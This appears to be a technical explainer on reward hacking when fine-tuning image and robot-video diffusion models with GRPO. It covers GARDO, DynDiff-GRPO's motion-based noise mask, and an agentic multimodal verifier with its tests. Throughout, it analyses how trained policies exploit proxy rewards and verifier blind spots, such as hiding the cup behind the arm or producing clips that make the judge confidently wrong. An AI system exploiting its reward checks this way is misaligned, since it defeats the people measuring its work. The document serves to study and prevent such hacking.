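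The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, at first the top 10%. That share grows by a tenth when a batch's average uncertainty is higher than in any of the previous 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when it is lower than in all of them. In practice, the share stayed near 10%. Because the cut-off is based on rank, the method flags about a tenth of the images however many the proxy has misjudged.

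GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy after 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the KL divergence passes a small threshold. This keeps an outdated reference from holding back a policy that has surpassed it. But as with the moving reference of Li and colleagues, the penalty no longer limits the policy's total distance from the original model.

GARDO's last component rewards variety. A vision model called DINOv3 turns each image into a list of numbers, which GARDO uses to measure how far the image is from its nearest neighbour in the group. GARDO multiplies positive advantages by this distance, so near-copies get only a small advantage, and leaves negative advantages unchanged. DiverseGRPO, another method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, instead adds a bonus to the reward of images that fall into small clusters, and it raised a measure of diversity by 13–18% at the same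 quality. An added bonus can lift a malformed image above a good one just because it looks unlike the others, whereas GARDO's multiplication can't make training favour a below-average image.

It can still favour a new hack. The first clip in which the arm hides the cup probably looks unlike the others in its group, so it would keep more of its advantage than an ordinary good clip. Once the arm hides the cup in the same way in most of the group's clips, those clips are nearly identical and their advantage shrinks.

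He et al. first tested GARDO on a toy problem with several clusters of high-reward points. The original model reached one of these clusters only a tenth as often as the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning converged on only a few clusters when the KL penalty was weak, and failed to raise the reward when it was strong. GARDO found all the clusters, including the rare one.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The table's other columns show scores that the policy did not train on. Higher is better in all of them.

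| Model | GenEval (proxy) | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$* | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

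*Without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation.

GARDO matched the proxy score of unrestrained GRPO and avoided about 85% of GRPO's drop in HPSv3 score. The GARDO-trained model still ended slightly below its starting point on both predictors of human preference, and GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty did better on both. GARDO's advantage over the penalised run is therefore that it raises the proxy score faster. He et al. stopped the penalised run before it reached a proxy score of 0.95, as GARDO did, so it is unknown how much quality that run would have kept at the same score.

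GARDO also does well on Aesthetic and ImageReward, which the paper reports as unseen metrics. But GARDO uses those two models to select which images to penalise, so they are not independent checks. The diversity score has a similar problem because it uses the same DINOv3 features as the diversity term. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are better evidence, although all three are learned models that could share blind spots.

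On the text-rendering task, GARDO's preference scores fell slightly with longer training. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, its proxy score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31. This is consistent with GARDO slowing reward hacking without stopping it. With DiffusionNFT as the training algorithm, GARDO improved the preference scores, but image diversity still fell by a third from its original level.

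The best evidence that GARDO helps a model learn something new comes from testing the model on drawing more objects than it trained on. GARDO reached 38% for ten objects and 18% for eleven, compared with 28% and 15% for GRPO with no penalty.

As a substitute for a better verifier, GARDO has two weaknesses. First, it does not change the score, so a flagged clip that hides the cup keeps its positive advantage, and the penalty only counteracts that advantage. A verifier that gives the clip zero would make the policy avoid it. Second, GARDO depends on auxiliary models that make different mistakes. If every available model scores robot videos by their appearance, they will all overrate the clip and GARDO will not flag it. If only the proxy correctly gives a high score to an unusual but successful grasp, GARDO will flag and penalise that grasp. He et al. acknowledge the dependence on auxiliary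 models and leave open whether the method scales to video.

### DynDiff-GRPO, step by step

Li and colleagues start from a different complaint. In a robot video, the table and walls should look the same in every rollout, while the arm and the objects should try different movements. A uniform sampler adds as much noise to the wall as to the gripper. If developers turn the noise down to protect the wall, the gripper explores less too. DynDiff-GRPO, which appears in both versions of their paper, sets the noise separately for each location and frame. Each denoising step works as follows:

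1. The sampler estimates the clean video, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$, as above.
2. It subtracts each frame of this estimate from the next, which leaves only what changes over time.
3. It subtracts the average change over the whole frame. This removes changes that affect every location alike, such as a general brightening, and leaves local motion.
4. It measures the size of the remaining change at each location and rescales the result to give an intensity map $D$. A second map, $B$, is 1 where $D$ lies above a chosen percentile and 0 elsewhere.
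5. It combines the two into a mask, $M = r + (1-r)(0.5D + 0.5B)$, where $r$ is the smallest share of noise that any location can receive.
6. It takes a CPS step with fresh noise of size $a = sM$:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\sqrt{1-M^2}\;\hat{x}_1 + sM\,\epsilon.$$

Consider two locations with $r=0.6$. (Li and colleagues list a "base noise level" of 0.6 among their training settings, but they don't identify it with $r$, so the value is only illustrative.) A nearly still patch of table has $D=0.1$ and $B=0$, so

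$$M = 0.6 + 0.4\,(0.05 + 0) = 0.62.$$

A fast-moving gripper has $D=0.8$ and $B=1$, so

$$M = 0.6 + 0.4\,(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.96.$$

After the step, total noise is the same at the gripper and the table. At the gripper, 92% of the noise variance is new, compared with 38% at the table, and the rest carries over. Rollouts that began alike will therefore diverge faster at the gripper.

The probability calculation has to use the same mask. If $\mu$ is the expected value of $x_s$ before the fresh noise, each location contributes

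$$\log p(x_s) = -\frac{(x_s-\mu)^2}{2(sM)^2} - \log(sM) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

At $s=0.5$, a deviation of 0.48 from the mean is one standard deviation at the gripper but about one and a half at the table. A formula that assumed equal noise everywhere would assign both deviations the same likelihood and give GRPO the wrong ratio $\rho$. The middle term would cancel when GRPO compares the old and new policies if the noise level were fixed, but it doesn't cancel here because the mask depends on each policy's own prediction.

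According to Li and colleagues, CPS and SAGE-GRPO keep only the squared distance from the mean in this formula. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which uses CPS to train a diffusion model for reasoning, explains that the formula's division by the noise puts most of the weight on late steps, which have little randomness, and that dropping it shifts learning towards the early steps, where samples vary more. DynDiff-GRPO keeps the division so that its probabilities are exact. No one has tested whether this reduces the exploration it gains from the mask.

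The mask adds noise where the policy already predicts motion, so it also reproduces the policy's mistakes. If the predicted cup stays on the table when the gripper should be lifting it, the mask treats the cup as still and gives it less noise than the empty gripper passing over it. In a clip where almost nothing moves, the percentile rule still marks the locations that change most, even though the change may be only flicker. The estimate of the clean video is also least accurate in the early steps, when the model determines the overall movement.

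### How much wider the exploration is

Since $M$ never exceeds 1, DynDiff-GRPO adds no more noise at any location than CPS does at its highest setting, where all the noise is new, and it adds less in still regions. It may add more noise everywhere than a weaker CPS setting does. If CPS used a uniform share of 0.6, a mask with $r=0.6$ would add at least as much noise at every location. Li and colleagues report no comparison in which both methods add the same total amount, so the effect of placing the noise well is hard to separate from the effect of adding more of it.

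DynDiff-GRPO also keeps two restraints, GRPO's usual clipping of ratios and a limit on the size of advantages. In June, Li and colleagues said they had lowered this limit from the usual 5 to 2.5 because their reward, which then used voting and a curriculum, often produced extreme values. The October reward uses neither, but the limit is unchanged. They say that isolating the reward's effect on stability would take a matched comparison.

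The other restraint is a KL-style penalty on the mean of each denoising step,

$$\left\|\frac{\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{old}}}\right\|^2,$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{old}}$ come from the policy that generated the rollouts. For two Gaussians with equal noise, this is twice the exact KL divergence. Li and colleagues prefer it to a penalty computed from log-probabilities, which in their experience gave too weak a signal for large video models.

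To test whether rollouts became more varied, they computed DINOv3 features for evenly spaced frames of each video, compared every pair of videos made from the same prompt, and averaged the distances:

$$D_{\mathrm{prompt}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\hat{z}_i^{\top}\hat{z}_j\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of videos and $\hat{z}_i$ joins the frame features of video $i$ into one vector of length 1. DynDiff-GRPO stayed above CPS on this measure throughout training. It also scored higher on a benchmark of robot videos.

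The distance between two videos is one minus the average similarity of their matching frames. Two clips of the same grasp therefore count as different if one runs a second behind the other, and so do two failed grasps in which the cup melts in different ways. A higher score could mean the policy is trying new movements, but new timing or new defects would also raise it.

The measure also doesn't involve the training data. Sixteen clips can differ greatly from each other and all be ordinary for the original model, or they can be nearly identical and all lie far outside anything it would have made. Li and colleagues could measure how far the rollouts leave the training distribution by the probability the original model assigns to them, or by the distance between their features and those of the nearest training clips, but they report neither.

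## How a verifying agent scores a generated robot video

DynDiff-GRPO makes the videos in a group differ more, but the reward still has to distinguish a new grasp from a new defect. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues use an agent for this, built around a multimodal model, meaning a language model that also accepts images. Their demonstrations use Doubao 2.1 Pro, a commercial model accessed over the internet. The model inspects the video and fills in a structured assessment, which fixed rules convert into a reward.

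| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Error it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind description | 32 evenly spaced frames, without the instruction | An account of what happens | Seeing the requested action because the instruction mentions it |
| Task requirements | The instruction | A frozen list of actions, objects, order and outcomes | Adjusting the standard to suit the clip |
| Joint judgment | The description, the list and the frames | Ratings for task, physics and image quality, with frame references | Judging a clip by its looks alone |
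| Second look | More frames and enlarged regions | Confirmed or revised ratings | Missing a brief or small event |
| Motion tracks | The clip and points to follow | Each point's path and visibility | Taking the arm's movement for the object's |
| Prediction surprise | The clip | A number, which prompts another look at the images | Overlooking physically odd motion |
| Requirement audit | The list, the ratings and the images | An accepted or repaired assessment | Omitted, invented or contradictory requirements |

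Before the tools run, a quality check can give zero to a clip that is unusable, such as one that shows a uniform colour.

The agent follows a fixed sequence of steps and must run both tools on every clip that passes the quality check. Developers can write adapters for further tools, but the agent can't find or add any itself. It does choose which frames and regions to examine again and whether to change its ratings based on the new evidence. The fixed order helps GRPO because all the videos in a group go through much the same procedure before the algorithm compares their scores.

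### Describing the clip before reading the task

Prompts for robot videos often describe the task as already done. One prompt that Li and colleagues print describes a robot arm putting a blue package in a bin, and adds that the task "is successfully completed without any abnormal situations". A judge that reads the prompt first may report success because the prompt states it. The October agent therefore describes the clip before it receives the prompt.

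The June verifier had no such blind step, but it wasn't always misled by the prompt. When one prompt said the robot had successfully lifted a white marker and a red object, the verifier rated the clip "Very Poor" because the marker was missing and the gripper passed through the red object.

The agent then turns the instruction into a list of requirements, which Li and colleagues call the task contract. In one of their demonstrations, the list has three requirements: the right arm must grasp a green cube, it must place the cube, and the left arm must stay still. The list is then frozen, so the agent can't decide after watching a clip that nudging the cube was good enough.

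In the joint judgment, the agent compares the description and the frames with this list. Approaching an object or touching it without effect doesn't count as success, but useful progress can earn partial credit. The agent must also point to the frames that support each judgment, so a person can check it later.

### Looking again at frames and regions

The second look begins with eight frames, from which the agent picks one or two regions to enlarge. If it asks for an impossible crop, it gets the full frame instead. For a clip of up to 81 frames, the agent reviews every frame. For a longer clip, it reviews up to 16 more frames from around the doubtful moments.

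This sampling leaves large gaps in long clips. One demonstration, in which a robot sweeps rubbish into a dustpan, has 1,119 frames. The first 32 sampled frames are about 36 frames apart, and even with 16 more, the agent looks at only 4% of the clip. If a generated carton jumped into the dustpan over 20 frames, the jump could easily fall between two samples.

*WorldReward*, which presents a reward model for worlds that respond to camera movements, addresses the same weakness differently. It cuts each pair of videos into chunks that match the actions, judges each chunk, and combines the judgments by vote. According to the paper, a judge of a whole long video can miss short-lived evidence or let the rest of the video dilute it. The October agent instead relies on its first pass to find where something may have happened.

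### Motion tracks from CoTracker3

CoTracker3 takes a video and a set of points and estimates where each point is in every frame. It computes visual features for each frame with a neural network and represents each point by the features around it at several scales. Li and colleagues draw the resulting paths over the frames and also give the agent each point's visibility.

If the points on the gripper move 100 pixels while those on the cube stay still, the arm has moved without the cube, however natural its movement looks. Comparing the two sets of points helps catch motionless-object failures that a passive scorer may overlook.

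The reverse inference is much weaker. A cube held by the gripper and one pushed by the robot's knuckle can trace the same path across the image. The paths are also two-dimensional, so lifting an object towards the camera may hardly change its path. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tracks do not establish contact or success.

The tracker can also be wrong. *Animal Pose Labeling Using General-Purpose Point Trackers* (2025) reports that CoTracker3 was unreliable on animal videos without further training, possibly because few good annotations exist for many species. Its solution was to fine-tune the tracker on each clip. Generated robot videos may cause similar trouble, and they add a problem that real footage doesn't have, because a point on a cube that melts has no correct position to track.

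### Prediction surprise from WMReward

*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WMReward, which measures how far a video departs from what V-JEPA 2 would have predicted. V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta that predicts features of missing frames instead of their pixels.

A window slides along the clip. At each position $k$, V-JEPA 2 receives the first part of the window, for example 8 frames out of 16, and predicts the features of the rest, $\hat z_k$. It then encodes the whole window, which gives the features $z_k$ that those later frames really have. The surprise is the average mismatch over all $K$ positions:

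$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(1-\cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\big).$$

It is zero if every prediction points in exactly the right direction, and it grows as the video departs from the predictions.

There is good evidence that this number carries information a multimodal model may lack. Yuan and colleagues had the video generator MAGI-1 produce 16 continuations of each filmed physical event and kept the least surprising one. This raised the score on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that compares the continuations with what really happened, from 55.2 to 60.3. When the multimodal model Qwen3-VL picked the most plausible continuation instead, the score was 54.4, slightly worse than without selection.

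But surprise doesn't measure whether a video follows the instruction. When Yuan and colleagues generated videos from text and kept the least surprising of eight, the share that passed a test of physical consistency rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the share that matched the prompt fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. They also found that V-JEPA 2 captures little information about weight and friction, which determine whether a gripper can hold an object.

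High surprise isn't a reliable sign of impossible physics either. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both scenes, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, with or without a platform. With the platform, the impossible clips, where the ball fell through, therefore had a lower average error than the possible ones.

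Hristov and colleagues then chose the best single cut-off on separate scenes and applied it to the rest. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips. In another test, with a smaller version of the model, shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error without changing the motion. Repeating one frame throughout usually raised the error, which would at least count against a robot that stands still. These tests used a different distance measure from WMReward's, and the second also gave the model the frames it was predicting, so the exact figures don't apply to WMReward. The results do show that the error needs to be interpreted.

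The demonstrations in the October paper support the same conclusion. Of seven clips, the least surprising, with a score of 0.409, shows a robot that never grasps the green cube. The next, at 0.428, shows a box that never moves. Two clips of successful sweeping score about 0.465. These are different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but a reward for low surprise would have ranked the two failures highest.

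Li and colleagues therefore leave surprise out of the reward formula and give it to the agent as feedback, after which the agent looks at the images again. A low surprise value can still mislead the agent by making it more confident in a clip where nothing happens.

### Auditing the requirements

After using the tools, the agent checks that its assessment covers every requirement, adds none of its own and contains no contradictions. For the sweeping clips, requiring the robot to sweep neatly would be a fault because the instruction doesn't ask for that. If the agent finds a fault, it returns to the images and corrects the assessment, for up to three rounds. A suggestion based on text alone can't overturn a judgment based on images. If it is still unclear whether the task failed, the agent makes a final visual check to decide whether the evidence establishes failure.

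### The reward rule

The agent never picks the reward itself. It chooses a level for each of three ratings, and each level has a fixed value:

- Task completion, $T$, is 1 for complete, 0.8 for mostly complete, 0.45 for partial and 0 for failed.
- Physical plausibility, $P$, is 1 for plausible motion, 0.75 for minor defects and 0.25 for major ones.
- Visual quality, $V$, is 1 for clear images, 0.8 for mild degradation and 0.3 for severe degradation.

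The score before any gate is

$$R_{\text{diag}} = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

Physics counts twice in the score, once in the sum and once as a multiplier. A completed task with clear images scores 1 if the motion is plausible, 0.83 with minor physical defects and 0.53 with major ones. A half-finished task with flawless physics and clear images scores 0.615, more than a completed task with a major defect such as the gripper passing through the object. Image quality matters little, since severe degradation takes only 0.07 off an otherwise perfect clip.

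If the robot handles the wrong object, $T$ can't exceed 0.2. With flawless motion and clear images, the total score can still reach 0.44 unless a gate applies.

The table gives the seven demonstrations. The values of $P$ and $V$ follow from each clip's score and verdict.

| Task | Verdict | $T$ | $P$ | $V$ | Before gates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cloth to the back of a counter | Mostly complete | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
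| Open a refrigerator drawer | Partial | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Put a can in a basket, then take the handle | Failed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Grasp and place a green cube | Failed | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0 |
| Move a box to the right | Failed | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.280 | None |
| Sweep up a carton and peel | Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sweep up several pieces of litter | Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

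In the drawer clip, the robot was to open the drawer fully with one arm, let go of the handle and keep the other arm still. The agent saw the drawer opening, but the other arm moved and the gripper was still on the handle at the end. It rated the task partial, the motion plausible and the images mildly degraded:

$$(0.70\times0.45 + 0.20\times1 + 0.10\times0.8)(0.5+0.5) = 0.595.$$

The 0.28 that the cube clip lost to the failure gate breaks down in the same way. The left arm stayed still as instructed, but $T=0$, so only the other two ratings contribute:

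$$(0 + 0.20\times1 + 0.10\times0.8)(0.5+0.5) = 0.28.$$

Without the gate, a failed clip could score up to 0.30. A clip with real partial progress, clear images and major physical defects scores 0.29, so a failed clip that looks good could outscore it.

### What each outcome does to a GRPO group

Li and colleagues distinguish three reasons a clip may get no credit. The evidence may show that the task failed. Something essential may not be visible in the video, so the agent can't justify giving credit. Or the evaluation may go wrong, for example because a tool crashes or the agent's report remains inconsistent.

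A video gets a reward of zero if the agent either establishes a failure or can't verify the content, and in both cases it stays in its group. Suppose 4 of 16 videos for the drawer task score 0.595 and the other 12 get zero. The 4 have an advantage of 1.73 and the 12 have −0.58, regardless of why they got zero. The two cases can differ only in how confident the agent is. In the can-and-basket clip, it recorded a failure but wasn't confident enough to treat it as confirmed, so the clip got zero under the uncertainty rule.

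In this group, the advantages would be the same without the gate, with all 12 failures keeping their score of 0.28, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The gate matters when failures would otherwise get different scores. For example, all 16 videos might fail at a hard task, 8 with plausible motion and a score of 0.28 before gating, and 8 with major physical defects and a score of 0.08. Without the gate, the first 8 would get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the policy would learn to produce better-looking failures. The gate makes all 16 advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

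Scoring a video zero when the evidence is hidden removes the incentive to hide the cup behind the arm, but a real grasp behind the arm also gets zero. Over many updates, the policy may shift toward grasps on the side facing the camera, even if other grasps are better.

An evaluation fault gives no reward, and the training program must retry or drop the clip. In the box clip, for example, the agent found no grasp, lift or movement to the right, but it did not determine whether the other arm had stayed still. Although both tools had run, the service marked the result unusable for training because that question was still open. It still returned a zero as a placeholder, which a training program that ignored the mark would have treated as a verdict.

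If the program drops one of the 12 zeros in the drawer example, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the other 15 videos. The successes then get 1.66 and the failures −0.60, so their scores change little. The dropped video is neither reinforced nor penalized. That is appropriate if a tool crashed at random, but some videos may confuse the agent every time. A retry may not help, because the agent runs at temperature zero, the setting at which a model gives its most likely answer. These videos avoid the penalty for ordinary failures, and as training makes ordinary failures rarer, some of their probability can move to the confusing videos. The share of dropped videos is therefore worth tracking during a run.

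### The June design

The June 2026 version of the paper used a different verifier. It first put the clip in an overall category, such as "Very Poor" or "Excellent", and gave a reason. Li and colleagues called this step planning. The verifier then scored the clip in stages with thresholds, covering image quality, instruction following, physics and task completion. Each stage had narrower questions, such as whether the background stayed the same or objects changed shape. The verifier voted on these sub-scores and could reconsider them in a reflection step. Li and colleagues reached this design through more than 20 rounds of manual revision.

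One printed example shows how much of the June scoring concerned appearance. The clip of the blue package received full marks for clarity, brightness, colour and consistency with the first frame, all of which it could have earned even if the gripper had never reached the package. In the October scoring, image quality as a whole has a weight of 10%, and a clip that fails the task loses that too. The June explanations also refer to only four frames of the clip, whereas the October agent starts with 32.

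The two versions differ most in their use of tools. In June, Li and colleagues rejected tools that detect objects or compare their paths, and left the judging to the multimodal model. The October version still criticises metrics based on object recognition or trajectory matching, because they don't directly assess physical interaction, but it brings back a point tracker as evidence. This is consistent with the criticism as long as the tracks inform the model's judgment without adding to the score. In the October design, a path that matches the expected one scores nothing unless the model also accepts that the robot did the task.

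The October design also went through 16 development versions. It replaces the separate stages with one joint judgment and the voting with an audit. Voting helps against random errors, as when a model answers the same question differently on different tries, but an audit can catch a systematic mistake, such as a forgotten requirement, that would have recurred in every vote.

### Where the agent can go wrong

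Contact is the hardest thing to verify. A grasp depends on a few millimetres of touch between gripper and object, often on the side facing away from the camera. The agent gave the cloth video a score of 0.860 although it had not fully established that the robot lifted the cloth clear of the counter. Li and colleagues describe the score as the agent's interpretation, not as confirmation of a lift.

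For the carton and peel, the agent inferred success from the use of the broom and the rubbish in the dustpan at the end, though no view showed every movement in between. This inference is sound for real footage, because rubbish doesn't get into a dustpan by itself, but a generated video can show it there without showing how it was swept in. A world model that learned to show a plausible broom and then a full dustpan would pass the same check without modelling the sweeping, and a robot that planned with it would learn nothing about how to sweep.

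A wrong requirement affects more of the later steps than a wrong observation does. If the agent drops "with the right arm" from its list, it judges the clip without that requirement in every later step, unless the audit reveals the omission. Such errors are likely to happen sometimes because the prompts mix commands with descriptions of the scene. In one prompt, the robot is to move a green object to a tray, and three other objects on the tray "remain undisturbed". It isn't obvious whether that phrase is a requirement or part of the description.

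The service also stores each list and reuses it, so one mistake can affect all 16 videos for a prompt. Reusing the list does hold those videos to the same standard, and a mistake that lowers every score equally cancels out in GRPO. But a missing requirement doesn't cancel out, because the policy can learn not to meet it, and sampling more videos won't reveal the error.

Nearly every step depends on the same model, which describes the frames, writes the requirements, rates the clip, rereads its evidence and audits the result. If three independent checks each missed a false contact 20% of the time, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. But if the same weakness caused every miss, the rate would stay at 20% no matter how many checks were added. The real rate is presumably somewhere in between, because enlarged crops give the model new evidence. The tracker and V-JEPA 2 are separate models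 with different weaknesses, but the agent's model still interprets their output.

Training then pushes the policy toward clips that exploit the agent's remaining errors. Giving zero credit for doubtful evidence protects against clips that make the agent unsure, but not against clips that make it confidently wrong, which are the ones GRPO reinforces. The coarse ratings help a little, since the policy can't gain by making a failed clip slightly sharper or smoother. But they also mean a single misreading can change the score a lot. The drawer clip would score 0.98 instead of 0.595 if the agent mistook it for a complete success.

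### The evaluation load

Careful checking is slow, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it. Li and colleagues train on 16 prompts per iteration with 16 videos each, which makes 256 evaluations per gradient update. The service handles at most 8 at a time, so an iteration takes at least 32 rounds. If each evaluation took a minute, for example, the evaluations for one update would take more than half an hour.

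Every evaluation takes several calls to the multimodal model, and more if the audit leads to repairs. The blind description requires 8,192 frames per iteration, and reviewing every frame adds 20,736 if the clips have 81 frames each. Storing the requirements saves some work, since 16 prompts need only 16 lists. Computing the surprise score may also be a bottleneck, because a single WMReward process serves all the evaluations and shares a graphics processor with the tracker.

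Developers can avoid the fees for a commercial model by running the agent on their own hardware with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Li and colleagues spread over four processors. This still requires computation, and Li and colleagues have not measured the cost of serving either model during training. The agent's workload grows in proportion to the number of videos, so doubling the group size to explore more would double the workload. DynDiff-GRPO is designed to get more variety from the same 16 videos instead.

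## What the robot-video experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested whether the October agent correctly judged a fixed set of clips. In a separate experiment, they measured how reinforcement learning changed the scores of several video models on a public benchmark. Neither experiment tracked the agent's errors while a policy trained against it.

### The October test on 180 clips

The clip test used 100 ordinary robot clips and 80 hacking examples or controls. Sixty of the 180 clips were negatives, which should earn no credit. Li and colleagues ran 14 configurations of the verifier on two backbones, the multimodal models that process the frames and produce the verdicts. In the simplest configuration, direct scoring, the backbone rates the clip without the agent's extra steps. A judge model then classified each result as reasonable or unreasonable.

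With Doubao 2.1 Pro as the backbone, the judge accepted the results for 132 of 180 clips (73.3%) with direct scoring and 178 (98.9%) with the full agent. False positives on the 60 negative clips fell from 50 to 0.

Direct scoring produced 50 false positives, but the judge rejected only 48 of its results. The judge must therefore have accepted at least two false positives as reasonable, possibly because its prompt was lenient. The false-positive count is more useful than the rejection count because GRPO reinforces behavior that receives undeserved credit.

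### How much of the drop comes from the gate

The full agent differs from direct scoring in that it inspects the clip more actively and has the failure gate. The other configurations help separate the effects of these two differences, but one important combination is missing.

| Verifier | False positives on 60 negative clips |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring, no failure gate | 50 |
| All other modules, no failure gate | 48 |
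| Failure gate on, one other module removed | 5 or 6 |
| Full agent | 0 |
| Direct scoring plus the failure gate | Not tested |

Without the gate, all the extra inspection reduced the count by only two. Adding the gate removed the other 48.

Without the gate, a clip that the agent correctly rates as failed can still score up to 0.30. If such a score counts as credit, the agent may have recognised many of the 48 failures that the formula rewarded. The gate can't detect a failure by itself, so for it to remove all 48, the agent must already have had grounds to withhold credit from each clip.

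The contribution of active inspection depends on how many of the 60 failures Doubao would have recognised without the agent's help. If it would have recognised 55, direct scoring with a gate would leave 5 false positives, and active inspection would account for removing only those 5. If it would have recognised only 10, active inspection would account for removing the other 50. The published results are consistent with either case. Running direct scoring with the gate on the same clips would show how many failures Doubao recognises without the agent, and would take much less compute than another training run.

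Removing any one module raised the error count from 0 to 5 or 6, which suggests that the modules help. But the remaining modules may compensate for the missing one, so these results don't show what would happen without any of them. Li and colleagues had also adjusted the full system on these same clips. Because it made no errors on them, removing a module could only leave the count unchanged or raise it, whether or not that module would matter on new clips. It would help to know whether the same clips went wrong each time. If so, they may simply be borderline cases, and if not, each module probably catches errors that the others miss.

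### Limits of the clips and labels

Li and colleagues tested all 16 development versions of the agent on the same 180 clips, so the zero false positives show how well they could fit the agent to those clips. Testing the final design on a separate set of clips, unused during development, would give a better estimate of how the agent performs on new ones.

Even for a random sample of new clips, zero errors in 60 would leave considerable uncertainty. If the true false-positive rate is $q$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^{60}$. This is 5% when

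$$q = 1-0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%,$$

so a rate near 5% would still be compatible with the result. With 256 videos per update, half of them failures, that rate would give credit to about six failed videos in every update.

The labels are also automatic, and the judge is Doubao 2.1 Pro, the same model as the better backbone. If Doubao mistakes a small gap between a gripper and a cube for contact, it may make that error as the verifier and then approve it as the judge. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what happened in the clip.

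Models of this kind have had particular trouble with robot failures. *PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 multimodal models on questions about videos. One set of 100 questions, from a collection of robot failures called RoboFail, asked whether a task had succeeded or whether an action was possible. People answered 97% of these correctly, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 72%, and Qwen3-VL-235B, the strongest open model overall, scored 71%. On questions from RoboVQA, a more general robot collection, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 93.6%, close to the human 95.5%. Doubao 2.1 Pro is newer and may do much better, but these results are a good reason to have people check the labels on failed clips.

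Li and colleagues made the hacking clips by editing videos, so the clips test only whether the agent catches tricks its developers already had in mind. A policy that trains against the agent may find errors that nobody thought to include. The October test contains no clips from such a policy, so it can't measure how well the agent performs under optimisation-driven shift.

### The June test against human labels

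The June version of the paper used a different verifier but compared its judgments with those of people. Li and colleagues took 100 varied instructions from AgiBotWorld-Beta, a robot dataset, and used the video model Kairos3.0-Robot to generate a clip for each. The verifier scored the clips, and human annotators labelled them on the same dimensions. The verifier and the annotators agreed on 91% of the overall results.

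| What the verifier judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Overall category of the clip ("planning") | 98% |
| Visual quality | 96% |
| Instruction following | 90% |
| Task completion | 87% |
| Physical compliance | 82% |

Agreement was lowest on physics and task completion, which matter most for a robot world model. The verifier matched people on every clip for clarity and brightness, but on only 85% of clips for the interaction between robot and object. With 100 clips, random variation alone means that overall agreement could be between about 84% and 95%.

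These percentages also combine false positives, which are failures that the verifier passed, with successes that it rejected. If the robot failed in 40 of the 100 clips, for example, 87% agreement on task completion could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 33%. The rate would be zero if all 13 disagreements were successes that the verifier rejected, and 33% if all 13 were failures that it passed.

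One of the verifier's printed reports contradicts itself, a kind of mistake that agreement figures can fail to reveal. The instruction was to bring a peeler into contact with a radish, ready to peel it, while the left arm touched nothing. According to one part of the report, the left arm holds the radish while the peeler slides along it, and according to another, the blade cuts in from about frame 15. But according to the part on task completion, the left arm touched nothing and the radish was not peeled. The verifier still gave the clip full marks in each part. The October agent's audit for contradictions is meant to catch errors like this.

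The June clips came from Kairos3.0 before this training. They are better evidence than edited clips of how the verifier handles a model's ordinary mistakes, but neither kind can reveal mistakes that training against the verifier would encourage. Human labels on clips from several points in a training run would reveal those mistakes.

### Training gains on PAI-Bench

Li and colleagues used the robotics part of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning improved the video models. For the Domain score, a multimodal model answers yes-or-no questions about each generated video, such as whether the gripper ends up holding the cup. The score is the percentage of answers that match the expected ones. The Quality score covers appearance and consistency, and the Overall score is the average of the Domain and Quality scores.

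The general-purpose model Cosmos-Predict2.5 rose from 83.61 to 84.41 on the Domain score, and Kairos3.0-Robot, which specialises in robot videos, rose from 83.87 to 86.95. The October version adds a third model, which gained 2.88 points. The robotics part has 913 questions, so the three gains equal about 7, 28 and 26 questions respectively.

A rough standard error for one score near 85% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{913}}\approx 0.012,$$

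or 1.2 points. If the before and after scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. The gain for Cosmos is about half of that, and the other two gains are nearly twice as large as it.

But the scores aren't independent, because both models are tested on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* recommends comparing models question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. If training corrected 60 of Kairos3.0's answers and made 32 others wrong, the net gain would be 28 questions, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If it corrected 120 and made 92 wrong, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be 1.6 points. The paper reports averages, which don't show which case is closer to the actual results.

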